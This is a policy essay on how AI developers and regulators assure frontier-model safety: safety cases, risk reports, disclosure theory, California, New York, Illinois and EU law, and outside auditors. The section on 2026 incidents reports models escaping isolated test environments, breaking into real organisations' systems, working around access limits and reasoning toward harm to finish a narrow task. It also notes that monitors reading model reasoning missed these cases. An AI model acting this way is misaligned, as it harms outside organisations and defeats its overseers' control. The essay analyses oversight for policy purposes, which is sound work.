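Without a good survey, staff views reach the public piecemeal. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports one such view, given after a colleague resigned over similar concerns. That estimate doesn't contradict the company's "low" rating, which covers only present models. But a reader who sees both could easily think that the researcher or the company is being dishonest.

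### Who must prove what

Greenblatt himself raises the main objection, that risk reports remove the developer's burden of proof. When there is little evidence either way, a failed safety case sounds like a reason to stop, but a risk report that finds no compelling evidence of danger sounds like a reason to go ahead. The company also decides what to investigate, so it can help keep that evidence scarce.

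He agrees that developers should carry the burden. But he predicts that if outsiders insisted on safety cases now, companies would write bad ones, and complaints about their quality wouldn't move anybody to take strong action. He also expects that employees would be less likely to look for signs of danger. He proposes that developers announce when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety, and perhaps include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise. He thinks outsiders should then call the situation unacceptable, but suggests they might save their loudest campaigning for when the risk is high or the evidence of it is compelling.

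This is a good answer for a public that can only complain, but a much weaker one for a regulator that can refuse permission, since the regulator can act on a bad safety case without starting a campaign. One commenter on the proposal similarly argued that the comparison looks quite different if somebody evaluates the safety cases and a developer can't do all the research it wants when they fall short.

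Another commenter doubted that the document's name matters much, arguing that researchers who would leave an extreme danger out of a safety case would also leave it out of a "risk report". Anthropic's August report gives this doubt some support. All eight of its main claims about misalignment are reassuring, including that harm is "low", that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and that damage is "likely to be mitigated". The misalignment section reads like a safety case, except that it sets no fixed limit on risk.

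Yet the same report also contains admissions that someone arguing for safety would have little reason to volunteer. Mowshowitz lists one case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring, and another in which the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. The policy's instruction to report changes and deviations probably did more to bring out such facts than the report's title did. If so, a regulator could get much of what Greenblatt wants by asking for the same information in safety cases.

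One practical advantage of Greenblatt's proposal is that a risk report can cover a model that only the company's staff use, whereas developers usually tie safety cases to releases. Another advantage, according to Karnofsky, is that Anthropic's risk reports are more likely to be honest and complete because they can't block a release. NASA's reporting system for pilots relies on the same idea, but NASA passes each warning to people who can fix the hazard. A risk report that can't block a release may go to people who have no power to act on it.

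### What practitioners thought in 2025

In 2025 a writer who had doubts about the value of AI safety cases emailed researchers who worked on them and combined the replies with quotations from published work. Only Joshua Clymer, the lead author of two of the safety-case papers discussed earlier, and one anonymous expert contributed by email. The survey found no agreement on whether safety cases would make AI much safer, or whether people working on AI governance should concentrate on them.

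Clymer thought most of the benefit came from clearer thinking. Working on safety cases had made him notice that a model might misbehave too rarely for tests to reveal it but often enough to cause a catastrophe in use. This is some evidence against Greenblatt's worry, since trying to argue for safety led Clymer to notice a danger. But he was writing about hypothetical systems and had no product to defend.

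He still considered risk reports the better choice in the near term. They take less work and restrict developers less, so politicians are more likely to accept them. He advised people in the United States to avoid the term "safety case" because it is associated with slow, burdensome regulation. He thought companies should report the risks they observe without trying to convince everyone that their systems are safe.

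The anonymous expert disagreed, saying that because developers want to deploy systems that may be unsafe, they should have to argue that those systems are safe enough. Buck Shlegeris, quoted in the survey, thought researchers spend far too much time on scenarios in which governments and companies will accept costly safety measures. The survey's author thought companies should ideally need strong safety cases, but doubted that more people should work on them now.

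Clymer's and Shlegeris's reasons concern what companies and legislatures will tolerate. They don't show that a risk report gives a decision-maker as much assurance as a safety case. A minister who already has the power to demand a safety case would misread those reasons by accepting a risk report instead.

### When silence gives a developer away

Whether readers take silence as permission depends on what they assume it means. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, sellers will reveal everything they know even if no law requires it.

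Suppose each developer's model has a safety score from 0 to 100, and every score is equally likely. Developers know their own scores and can publish proof for almost nothing. They can stay silent but can't lie. Customers favour models they expect to be safer. If everyone stays silent, customers assume the average, 50, so every developer with a higher score gains by publishing. Customers then infer that a silent developer scored below 50, and assume 25 on average. Now everyone above 25 publishes. This continues until customers assume that a silent developer has a score of 0, and only a developer with that score has nothing to gain by publishing.

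The result depends on buyers assuming the worst when a seller discloses nothing, and real buyers often don't. Before American law required nutrition labels on food, makers of low-fat salad dressing tended to label it, while many makers of fattier dressing did not. Alan Mathios (2000) found that the fattiest dressings lost sales once labels became compulsory, so shoppers evidently hadn't treated a missing label as proof of a fatty dressing. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) found a similar pattern in a laboratory game, where players who received no information weren't suspicious enough of the people withholding it.

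Dangerous-capability tests meet the conditions even less well. Customers may not care whether a model can help with weapons, since the victims would mostly be other people, and a high score in virology may even suggest a better product. Publishing the details could also help an attacker or a rival. Readers can't easily verify a low score, which may only mean that the testers made little effort. A regulator that can refuse a release is in a better position than customers, because it can announce in advance that it will treat a missing result as a bad one.

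### When a developer may not have looked

Ronald Dye (1985) examined what happens when the seller may have no information to reveal. If the seller stays silent, an outsider can't tell whether the seller is hiding bad news or doesn't know.

In the example above, let *p* be the chance that a developer has tested its model. A developer that has tested publishes any score above some cut-off *t*. The silent group consists of developers that never tested, whose models average 50, and developers that tested and scored below *t*, whose models average *t*/2. At the cut-off a developer gains nothing either way, so *t* must equal the average score of the whole silent group:

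*t* = [(1 − *p*) × 50 + *p* × (*t*/100) × (*t*/2)] / [(1 − *p*) + *p* × (*t*/100)]

which gives

*t* = 100 × √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*))

| Chance that a developer has tested | Scores it keeps quiet about | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Below 9 | 90% |
| 90% | Below 24 | 68% |
| 75% | Below 33 | 50% |
| 50% | Below 41 | 29% |

Even if nine developers in ten have tested, nearly a quarter of those that tested can hide their results by passing as untested. If only half have tested, customers will treat a silent developer as if it had scored 41, not far below average, although its true score may be close to zero.

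In Dye's model, chance determines whether the seller is informed. An AI developer can choose whether to find out, which makes the problem worse. If a bad result would hurt the developer whether it publishes or stays silent, it may be better off skipping the test or running it carelessly. Greenblatt worries about a version of this inside companies, where staff might stop sharing evidence of risk with each other if it could end up in a public report.

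A duty to publish results could therefore lead to fewer results. To avoid this, a decision-maker can require developers to run the tests, or at least to list every test they ran, when they ran it and how hard the testers tried. Readers could then distinguish a developer that hadn't run a test from one that had withheld the result. Anthropic's rule on disclosing each redaction works similarly, because a marked redaction shows that the company has the information. Only an outside reader with access to the full text can tell whether the redaction protects the public or the company.

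### What the incidents of 2026 taught

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached another company's systems. Anthropic then began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

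Until then, Anthropic had been silent about such incidents because it didn't yet know of them, which is the kind of silence Dye described. Readers would have been wrong to take it as good news or to suspect a cover-up. Anthropic looked for incidents because a competitor had published, and this benefit of disclosure doesn't depend on readers punishing anyone.

The first account needed corrections to both its search and its explanation. The search had covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set containing the fourth incident, which involved Opus 4.6. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because somebody had left the tests connected to the internet and the models appeared to believe that everything they could reach was simulated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, added that the models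 themselves were also at fault, because they reasoned in ways that favoured carrying on and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

In its fuller assessment in September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based only on what they had written. It blamed its wish to publish quickly. Trading some accuracy for speed seems fair, since other developers could start their own searches in July, but only because Anthropic kept investigating and published the corrections. A decision-maker who wants both speed and accuracy could ask for a prompt notice followed by a full analysis.

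The company also widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious, which is much better evidence than a statement that no incidents have been found. It isn't conclusive, because Claude was judging other Claude models. Some new monitors that Anthropic tried, which read a model's reasoning, missed the worst of the incidents because that reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

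Publishing how many test runs were searched lets readers estimate how rare the behaviour was. The first three incidents involved six runs out of about 141,000, or one in 23,500. If testers had drawn similar runs at random, they would have needed around 70,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. That number makes it seem as though no practical test could have given warning.

But when Anthropic built a test that recreated the rare circumstances, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe because they had never included a cybersecurity exercise with conflicting signs of whether it was real and no permitted way to finish it. Anthropic has since added such exercises, and any developer that reads the account can do the same. Two newer models still took harmful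 actions about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that the test was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to the real world.

Smaller failures can be informative too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases with minimal effects, such as models working around access limits or submitting a form on a real website when they should not have. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and notified the government agencies involved. It plans to publish such reports more often, alongside its system cards and risk reports.

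A developer that searches its records thoroughly for incidents and publishes what it finds may look more dangerous than one that does neither. A regulator comparing the two should ask each how many records it searched, what method it used, and whether that method would have found an incident the developer already knew about.

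## What the laws require and who checks

A regulator can demand answers to questions like these only if the law gives it the right to. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, and the European Union covers them in its AI Act. The three American laws rely almost entirely on disclosure. The EU also expects a developer to argue that its model's risks are acceptable. Only the EU lets officials order a model off the market because it is too dangerous.

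| Law | Fixed by rule | Must be argued | Only disclosed | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Which developers it covers, which subjects they must address, and a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents | Only the reasons for changing a framework or redacting a document | Framework, summaries of risk assessments, incidents | Nobody, under this law |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, plus any rules the financial regulator adds | Much the same | Much the same | Nobody has to approve it |
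| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, with a 72-hour deadline and a yearly audit | Much the same | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | Nobody has to approve it, but the developer must have registered |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties to assess and reduce risk, and deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting incidents | Why the model's risks are acceptable | A full report to the regulator, and sometimes a public summary | Nobody has to approve it, but the Commission can order a withdrawal later |

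### Three American states

SB 53, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they handle ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. The law doesn't prescribe the framework's content, so each company decides where to set its thresholds and what happens when a model reaches one.

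When a large developer releases a model, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing these summaries is enough. The law does not prohibit a release because of the assessment results, however bad they are.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The public can't read these summaries, but officials can use them to learn about models that never go on sale.

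Two other provisions make the disclosures more trustworthy. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents can report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, and their employer may not punish them for it. An engineer outside that group who found a gap in a filter would have to rely on California's ordinary whistleblower law.

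The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought the act into line with California's and removed the ban. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

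Hochul had a point, since a company can't easily predict what a court will call unreasonable. But a regulator could have supplied the missing detail, and the amended act created an office that might. The law firm Davis Polk explains that this office, within the state's Department of Financial Services, will administer the act. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, says the department has broad powers to write and enforce rules. California's Office of Emergency Services has much narrower powers, mainly to decide how developers report incidents and which federal rules count as equivalent.

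Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law goes significantly further than the other two by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Advocates had wanted audits in the earlier laws too but didn't get them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

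From 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. Filing is more like registering a business than getting a licence that depends on a safety test, because the statement covers matters such as the company's names, addresses and main owners.

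### The European duty to justify

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Companies must show that they comply with the Act, either by signing the code or in some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

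That chapter requires a Model Report for each model, in which the developer must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and what safety margins it has allowed. The developer must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, explain how it decided to go ahead, and say whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision.

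This is most of a safety case. Anthropic judged that the remaining risk of Mythos 5.1 helping someone make a weapon was low but not negligible. It would also have to explain why that risk was low enough, and what discovery, such as an easy way around the filters, would change its mind.

The Code is weaker than a licensing system in two respects. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, although it has to justify them, and it can start selling the model before anyone has accepted the argument in its report. An offshore operator in Britain had to wait until HSE accepted its safety case. Under the Code, the developer is supposed to send the report to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if it acts in good faith and sends an interim version at once.

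The Code also requires a company to have independent outside evaluators test the model. The company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could become important because few people can do the work.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand documents, test a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall can't undo the publication of the model's weights. It can demand new safeguards only after its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, which shifts the burden of proof from the developer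 to the regulator.

### The break-in that nobody had to report

In the incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, its escaped models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. California officials said the incident fell below the threshold for a mandatory report.

The wording of SB 53 shows how that can happen. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", and the law recognises four:

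| Incident | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights | It leads to death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | The harm is on the scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a model | It causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it didn't happen in a test designed to provoke the deception |

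A break-in that injures nobody, does limited damage and involves no deception of the developer meets none of these four definitions. The Illinois General Assembly copied all four, so its 72-hour deadline would not have applied. The EU Code is broader. It lists serious cybersecurity breaches among reportable incidents, with the first report due within five days. That wording could cover an attack carried out by a model, though it is less clear whether it covers a model still in testing.

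This gap is particularly bad for SB 53, whose main purpose is to gather evidence. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes an "evidence dilemma": legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. Legislators would want evidence of a containment failure at a leading developer, and the public learned of this one because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Ziosi lists better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to secure.

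A better definition would depend on what the model did rather than whether anyone got hurt. For example, the law could require developers to report any case in which a model gained unauthorised access to a system outside the company. Pilots similarly report near misses to NASA, even when no one is hurt.

Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts found only four break-ins, which suggests that a duty to report them would not overwhelm officials with trivial reports. There would be more reports if the duty also covered lesser cases, such as a model submitting a form on a real website, but a state could collect those in a quarterly list.

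Changing the definition still wouldn't help with incidents that the developer overlooks. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and Illinois's when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred. Anthropic took about seven months to notice that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real organisation's systems. The state laws require a company to describe how it identifies incidents, but they don't specify how thoroughly it must look for them.

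### Auditing a company against its own framework

From 2028, an Illinois auditor will report on whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. This could be valuable because an auditor with access to the logs might find, for example, that a classifier missed some traffic for eleven months when the developer had promised in its framework that it would cover all of it.

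But the law leaves the content of the framework to the company, so the auditor has no outside standard for how safe a model should be. Suppose a framework bars the company from releasing any model that scores above 0.80 on a virology exercise, and a new model scores 0.87. The company can raise the limit to 0.90, release the model, and publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days. The auditor can then report full compliance. The law doesn't require the justification to be good, and the auditor's recommendations cover how to comply better, not where to set the limit.

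Something similar happened in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it. An auditor of this kind would have checked the company against the narrower version. The company had reasons for the change, and an auditor might have found them convincing, but it wouldn't have been the auditor's job to decide whether the change was justified.

The penalties also give companies a reason to be vague. A company can face a fine for breaking a precise promise in its framework, but not for making a weak one. A cautious lawyer would advise it to write that it "may consider" a pause, as most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues studied had done before any of these laws took effect. A law could counter this by requiring every framework to include certain content, such as a measurable threshold and the action it triggers. Or it could follow the EU and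 make the company defend its criteria to an official.

Yearly audits are also infrequent compared with model releases. A developer that kept releasing models as quickly as Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 could release four between audits. Readers might then wait 13 months to learn about a fault in the first one, since the company has 30 days to publish the audit report.

### Who would have to prove what

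Two proposals from late 2026 would add a power to stop releases, but they appear to put the burden of proof on opposite sides.

*Guardrails for growth*, a report of 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release" and the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it isn't a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. If it concluded that a model was dangerous and the developer disagreed, nothing would oblige the developer to act. The committee also wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

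If Britain closed these gaps, a developer would have to submit its evidence before release, and a public official could reject it. That is close to the system HSE ran offshore. But companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, a limit that the committee recognises and that HSE didn't face. Britain could keep a model off its own market, but it couldn't stop a foreign company from training one or publishing the weights. The committee treats irreversible releases, such as publishing weights, as a separate gap.

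The government hasn't gone as far. In an exchange on 30 November with Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Under the first, people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene, which could mean anything from switching off a faulty product to refusing a release.

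The other proposal comes from a developer, Anthropic. It supported SB 53, but in June 2026 it published a framework for going further, and Amodei has argued that transparency is no longer enough. In October the company gave American lawmakers a draft bill. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the government could under the bill block the launch of a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. California defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same terms. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, adds that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block a release, and that the danger would have to be imminent.

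Requiring the department to go to a judge makes it harder for a government to use the power to punish a company it dislikes. But if the department has to prove an imminent danger, the power will be useless in the cases that have come up so far. Even Anthropic had no compelling evidence that the risk from Opus 4 was high, and a government lawyer would have had even less. Under such a law, a less careful developer could have released the same model with no new safeguards.

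The full draft may deal with this, but it isn't public. Neely expects the bill's usefulness to depend on its definitions, the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent", and warns that companies which draft their own rules tend to choose requirements they can meet. Anthropic deserves credit for proposing any requirements at all. OpenAI took a more modest position when Illinois legislators voted. MultiState reports that the company backed the three state laws as a de facto national standard.

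### The case for going no further yet

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that lawmakers should start by requiring transparency because AI develops too quickly for fixed rules to keep up. Evidence supports this, since Anthropic already plans to retire the DNA-screening test it used on Mythos 5.1. Compute thresholds also become outdated, and although California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, only the legislature can adopt them.

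Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state laws. A developer that has to satisfy several slightly different statutes will spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on testing. Heavier duties would also be hardest on the smaller companies trying to catch up. Legislators had this in mind when they limited most of SB 53's duties to companies with large revenues.

AEI's argument is convincing about fixed tests but much less convincing about a duty to justify a release. A developer that has to explain why its model is safe enough can use current tests and change them as often as every month. The EU Code relies on this approach and prescribes few specific tests.

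A more serious difficulty with going further is that somebody has to judge the justifications. An agency without enough experts would probably approve whatever it received, as the officials responsible for the Nimrod did, or refuse models for poor reasons. An official approval reassures people who would otherwise have stayed alert, and a wrong refusal keeps a useful system from the people it could help. These risks are a good reason to hire the experts before giving the agency the power to approve or refuse models, but a poor reason to wait for more evidence, because under the present laws much of that evidence doesn't have to reach the government.

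### Who picks and pays the auditor

In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. For security, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and forbid notes or copies.

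But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire someone else next year. This arrangement can bias audits, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the factories they visited later polluted less.

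The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Judging an AI company's internal controls is harder than measuring soot. That probably makes the problem worse for AI, because a lenient judgement is harder to expose than a false measurement.

Letting developers choose their auditor can make audits less reliable even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three firms are qualified, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a non-compliant developer complied. If the developer can sound out all three and hire the most favourable, the chance of a wrong pass rises from 10% to 27% (1 − 0.9³).

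Illinois could avoid this by collecting a fee from developers and assigning the auditors itself. It would have few to assign at first. MultiState notes that the 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half to build up the expertise. People who already have it also change jobs. Of the people listed as writers or advisers on Ziosi's report, one now works for Anthropic, another for OpenAI and a third for the California office that receives incident reports. A state that assigned auditors would therefore need rules on how soon someone could audit a former employer or go to work for a company they had audited.

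### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which no American law requires. Anthropic described its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026, and OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors | Illinois auditor, from 2028 |
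|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the checking? | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | One qualified third party |
| Who chooses them? | Anthropic | OpenAI | The developer |
| What can they see? | Much of what an employee can | What falls within an agreed scope | Whatever the audit reasonably needs |
| What can the company hold back from publication? | Narrow redactions, but it can't veto a report | Confidential information, and it can ask for a delay | Trade secrets and security-sensitive material |
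| Can they stop a release? | No | No | No |

Anthropic's arrangement gives one organisation deeper access, which should ease the access problems METR had in its first review. Someone who can look around may also find a problem that no questionnaire would have covered. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI spreads the work among four organisations with different skills. Goodfire specialises in examining the inside of a model rather than its answers. If one assessor is too friendly or makes a mistake, another may notice. But the agreed scopes can leave gaps between assessors, and an assessor that finds something worrying just outside its scope may have no right to pursue it. A request to delay publication could also matter a lot, because an assessment that appears a month after release can't help anyone decide whether to allow the release.

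More evaluators don't necessarily mean more independence. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot at METR would affect both. Anthropic also invested in Goodfire in 2025. Under the Illinois rule, a firm that Anthropic partly owns couldn't audit Anthropic. It could audit OpenAI, though OpenAI has reason to worry about a rival's investment in its auditor.

Anthropic likens the METR staff to resident bank examiners, officials who work full-time inside large banks. The comparison is accurate about access but misleading about power. A bank can't choose its examiners or end the arrangement, and the agency that sends them can order the bank to change what it does, whereas METR can only publish.

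Even real bank examiners can become too close to the banks they watch. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. He reported in 2009 that they had been too deferential to the banks, and one supervisor told him that this deference set in within weeks of arriving. METR's staff already have friends at the companies they evaluate, and sharing an office with them will probably make it harder to write a harsh report. Rotating people every year or so would help, but with only six of them, the arrangement would lose some of the knowledge that makes it useful.

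The right to publish has been tested once, when Anthropic heavily redacted METR's October assessment of its research to avoid helping other developers move faster. Byrne raised the redactions with the prime minister and asked whether the companies would go along with principles like his.

Anthropic may well have a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, since rivals would read it too, but that reason doesn't apply to a regulator that could keep it confidential, as bank supervisors do with examiners' reports. Yet the Illinois General Assembly's act only requires developers to give the state the redacted version of an audit, even when officials ask to see more. The act also exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected that the state might obtain some. Giving the state a right to demand these reports would add little burden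 for developers and would let someone other than the company judge whether the redactions were justified.

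## Choosing the form of assurance for a given decision

The American state laws put much the same duties on a large developer whether it is about to release a harmless model or one that could help someone make a weapon. A decision-maker who is free to choose would do better to match the form of assurance to the decision. Regulators in other fields have long had to decide how much to settle in advance and how much to leave until a case comes up, and there is a body of theory on how to do so.

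### What to settle in advance

With a speed limit, drivers know before they set out how fast they may go, whereas under a law against dangerous driving, a court decides afterwards whether a particular driver went too fast. Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the looser law a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) argues that rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out the right answer beforehand, while standards cost more each time somebody has to interpret or apply them. A rule is therefore worth the extra cost when the same situation keeps coming up.

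Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator spends $10 million writing a rule about biological risk and $50,000 each time it checks a model against the rule. Setting up a team to review safety cases costs $1 million, and each review costs $500,000. The rule becomes cheaper after 20 decisions, since (10 − 1)/(0.5 − 0.05) = 20. But if the test in the rule goes out of date after a year, rewriting it is worth the cost only if the regulator makes 20 such decisions every year. Developers might produce that many minor updates, but they are much less likely to produce that many models close to posing a new danger.

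Kaplow also found that people are more likely to do what the law wants when they can easily find out what it requires. A developer that knows which filter it needs can start building it during training, but one that has to persuade a reviewer may learn too late what the reviewer wanted. Safety cases avoid the worst of this problem because the reviewer decides before release, whereas a court applying a standard decides after somebody has acted.

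*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by the stage of a firm's work it targets. A regulator can tell firms which technology to use, which works if the firms are alike and their technology is stable. It can limit the harm firms cause, which works if it can measure that harm cheaply. If neither condition holds, it can require firms to analyse their own hazards and plan how to control them.

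Food safety is one example. American inspectors used to check meat by looking at and smelling carcasses, which is a poor way to find bacteria. Under rules issued in 1996, each meat or poultry plant has to identify the points where it can control contamination, set a limit for each point and decide what it will do if it exceeds the limit. Inspectors can examine the plan and the records, but the plant doesn't need approval before it starts work.

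Fixed rules seem unsuitable as the main way to assure the safety of frontier AI, as with meat plants, because nobody can count the catastrophes a safeguard has averted and developers change their methods within months. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI in general, arguing that its uses are too varied and changeable for fixed rules to be the main approach. The paper would still allow narrow rules for well-specified problems, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis-line details to anyone who asks how to harm themselves.

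Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that firms with a duty to plan probably won't carry out expensive plans for the public's benefit unless the regulator can make them. A safety case that needs the regulator's acceptance partly solves this problem, because the developer can't sell the product until it has persuaded the regulator that the plan is good enough.

Coglianese and Lazer treat disclosure as a goal in its own right when its purpose is to inform the public, and as an elementary form of management regulation when its purpose is to make managers notice the harm they cause. A legislator should know which purpose a disclosure law serves, because a report meant only to make managers pay attention could go to the regulator in confidence, but one meant to inform the public has to be public and readable.

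Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases over specific rules when experts can't say which precise actions would make a system safe enough, when rules are slow to change, and when developers know far more than the regulator. Safety cases are also easier to justify if the possible harm is large and the few companies affected can afford the work. Buhl and colleagues think frontier AI meets most of these conditions. They suggest that once developers have shown how to protect a model with a given ability, regulators could make the same protection a rule for later models with that ability.

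*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar progression for regulation as a whole. Legislators would begin with a broad principle, such as a duty on developers to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators would watch closely how developers applied it, perhaps from permanent desks in the companies' offices, and write more specific rules as good practice emerged. Some requirements could be specific from the start. Schuett and colleagues think regulators can already list the information developers must report, but would keep any duty to screen training data fairly general.

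American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules towards principles, starting in the 1990s. The rules had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island, yet were considered too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators at first knew more than the industry because the US military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators have started out knowing less.

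Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven stated assumptions, and they say that relying more heavily on rules might be better if some of these are wrong. The most doubtful one today is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They expected regulators to have some of the necessary expertise soon and to borrow the rest, but more than two years later, qualified reviewers are still scarce. If nobody can judge how developers apply a principle, the developers in effect decide what it means.

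### Seven conditions to check

A decision-maker can turn this theory into questions about the case at hand.

| Condition | What to ask | What the answer favours |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the hazard | Can experts describe how the harm would happen, and do they broadly agree? | If so, a rule; if not, a safety case |
| Measurement | Can an inspector measure the harm, or something that closely follows it? | If so, a numerical limit; if not, a safety case |
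| Ability of the reviewers | How often do they accept a bad safety case? | If seldom, a safety case; if often, a rule |
| The developer's interests | What does the developer lose if the answer is no? | If a lot, outside testing and review under any form |
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the step, and how quickly? | If so, disclosure or a rule, with monitoring; if not, approval beforehand |
| Time | How long is there to decide, and how long will the evidence stay true? | If there is little time, a rule written in advance |
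| Power to act | Who can stop the system on the day bad news arrives? | If nobody can, disclosure, with pressure to create that power |

People can understand a hazard without being able to measure it. Biologists can describe the steps to a biological weapon in some detail, but nobody can directly measure how much a model raises the chance that someone completes them. A substitute measure, such as a score on a virology test, is useful only if it would rise as the danger rose. Anthropic came to doubt that its DNA-screening test met this condition.

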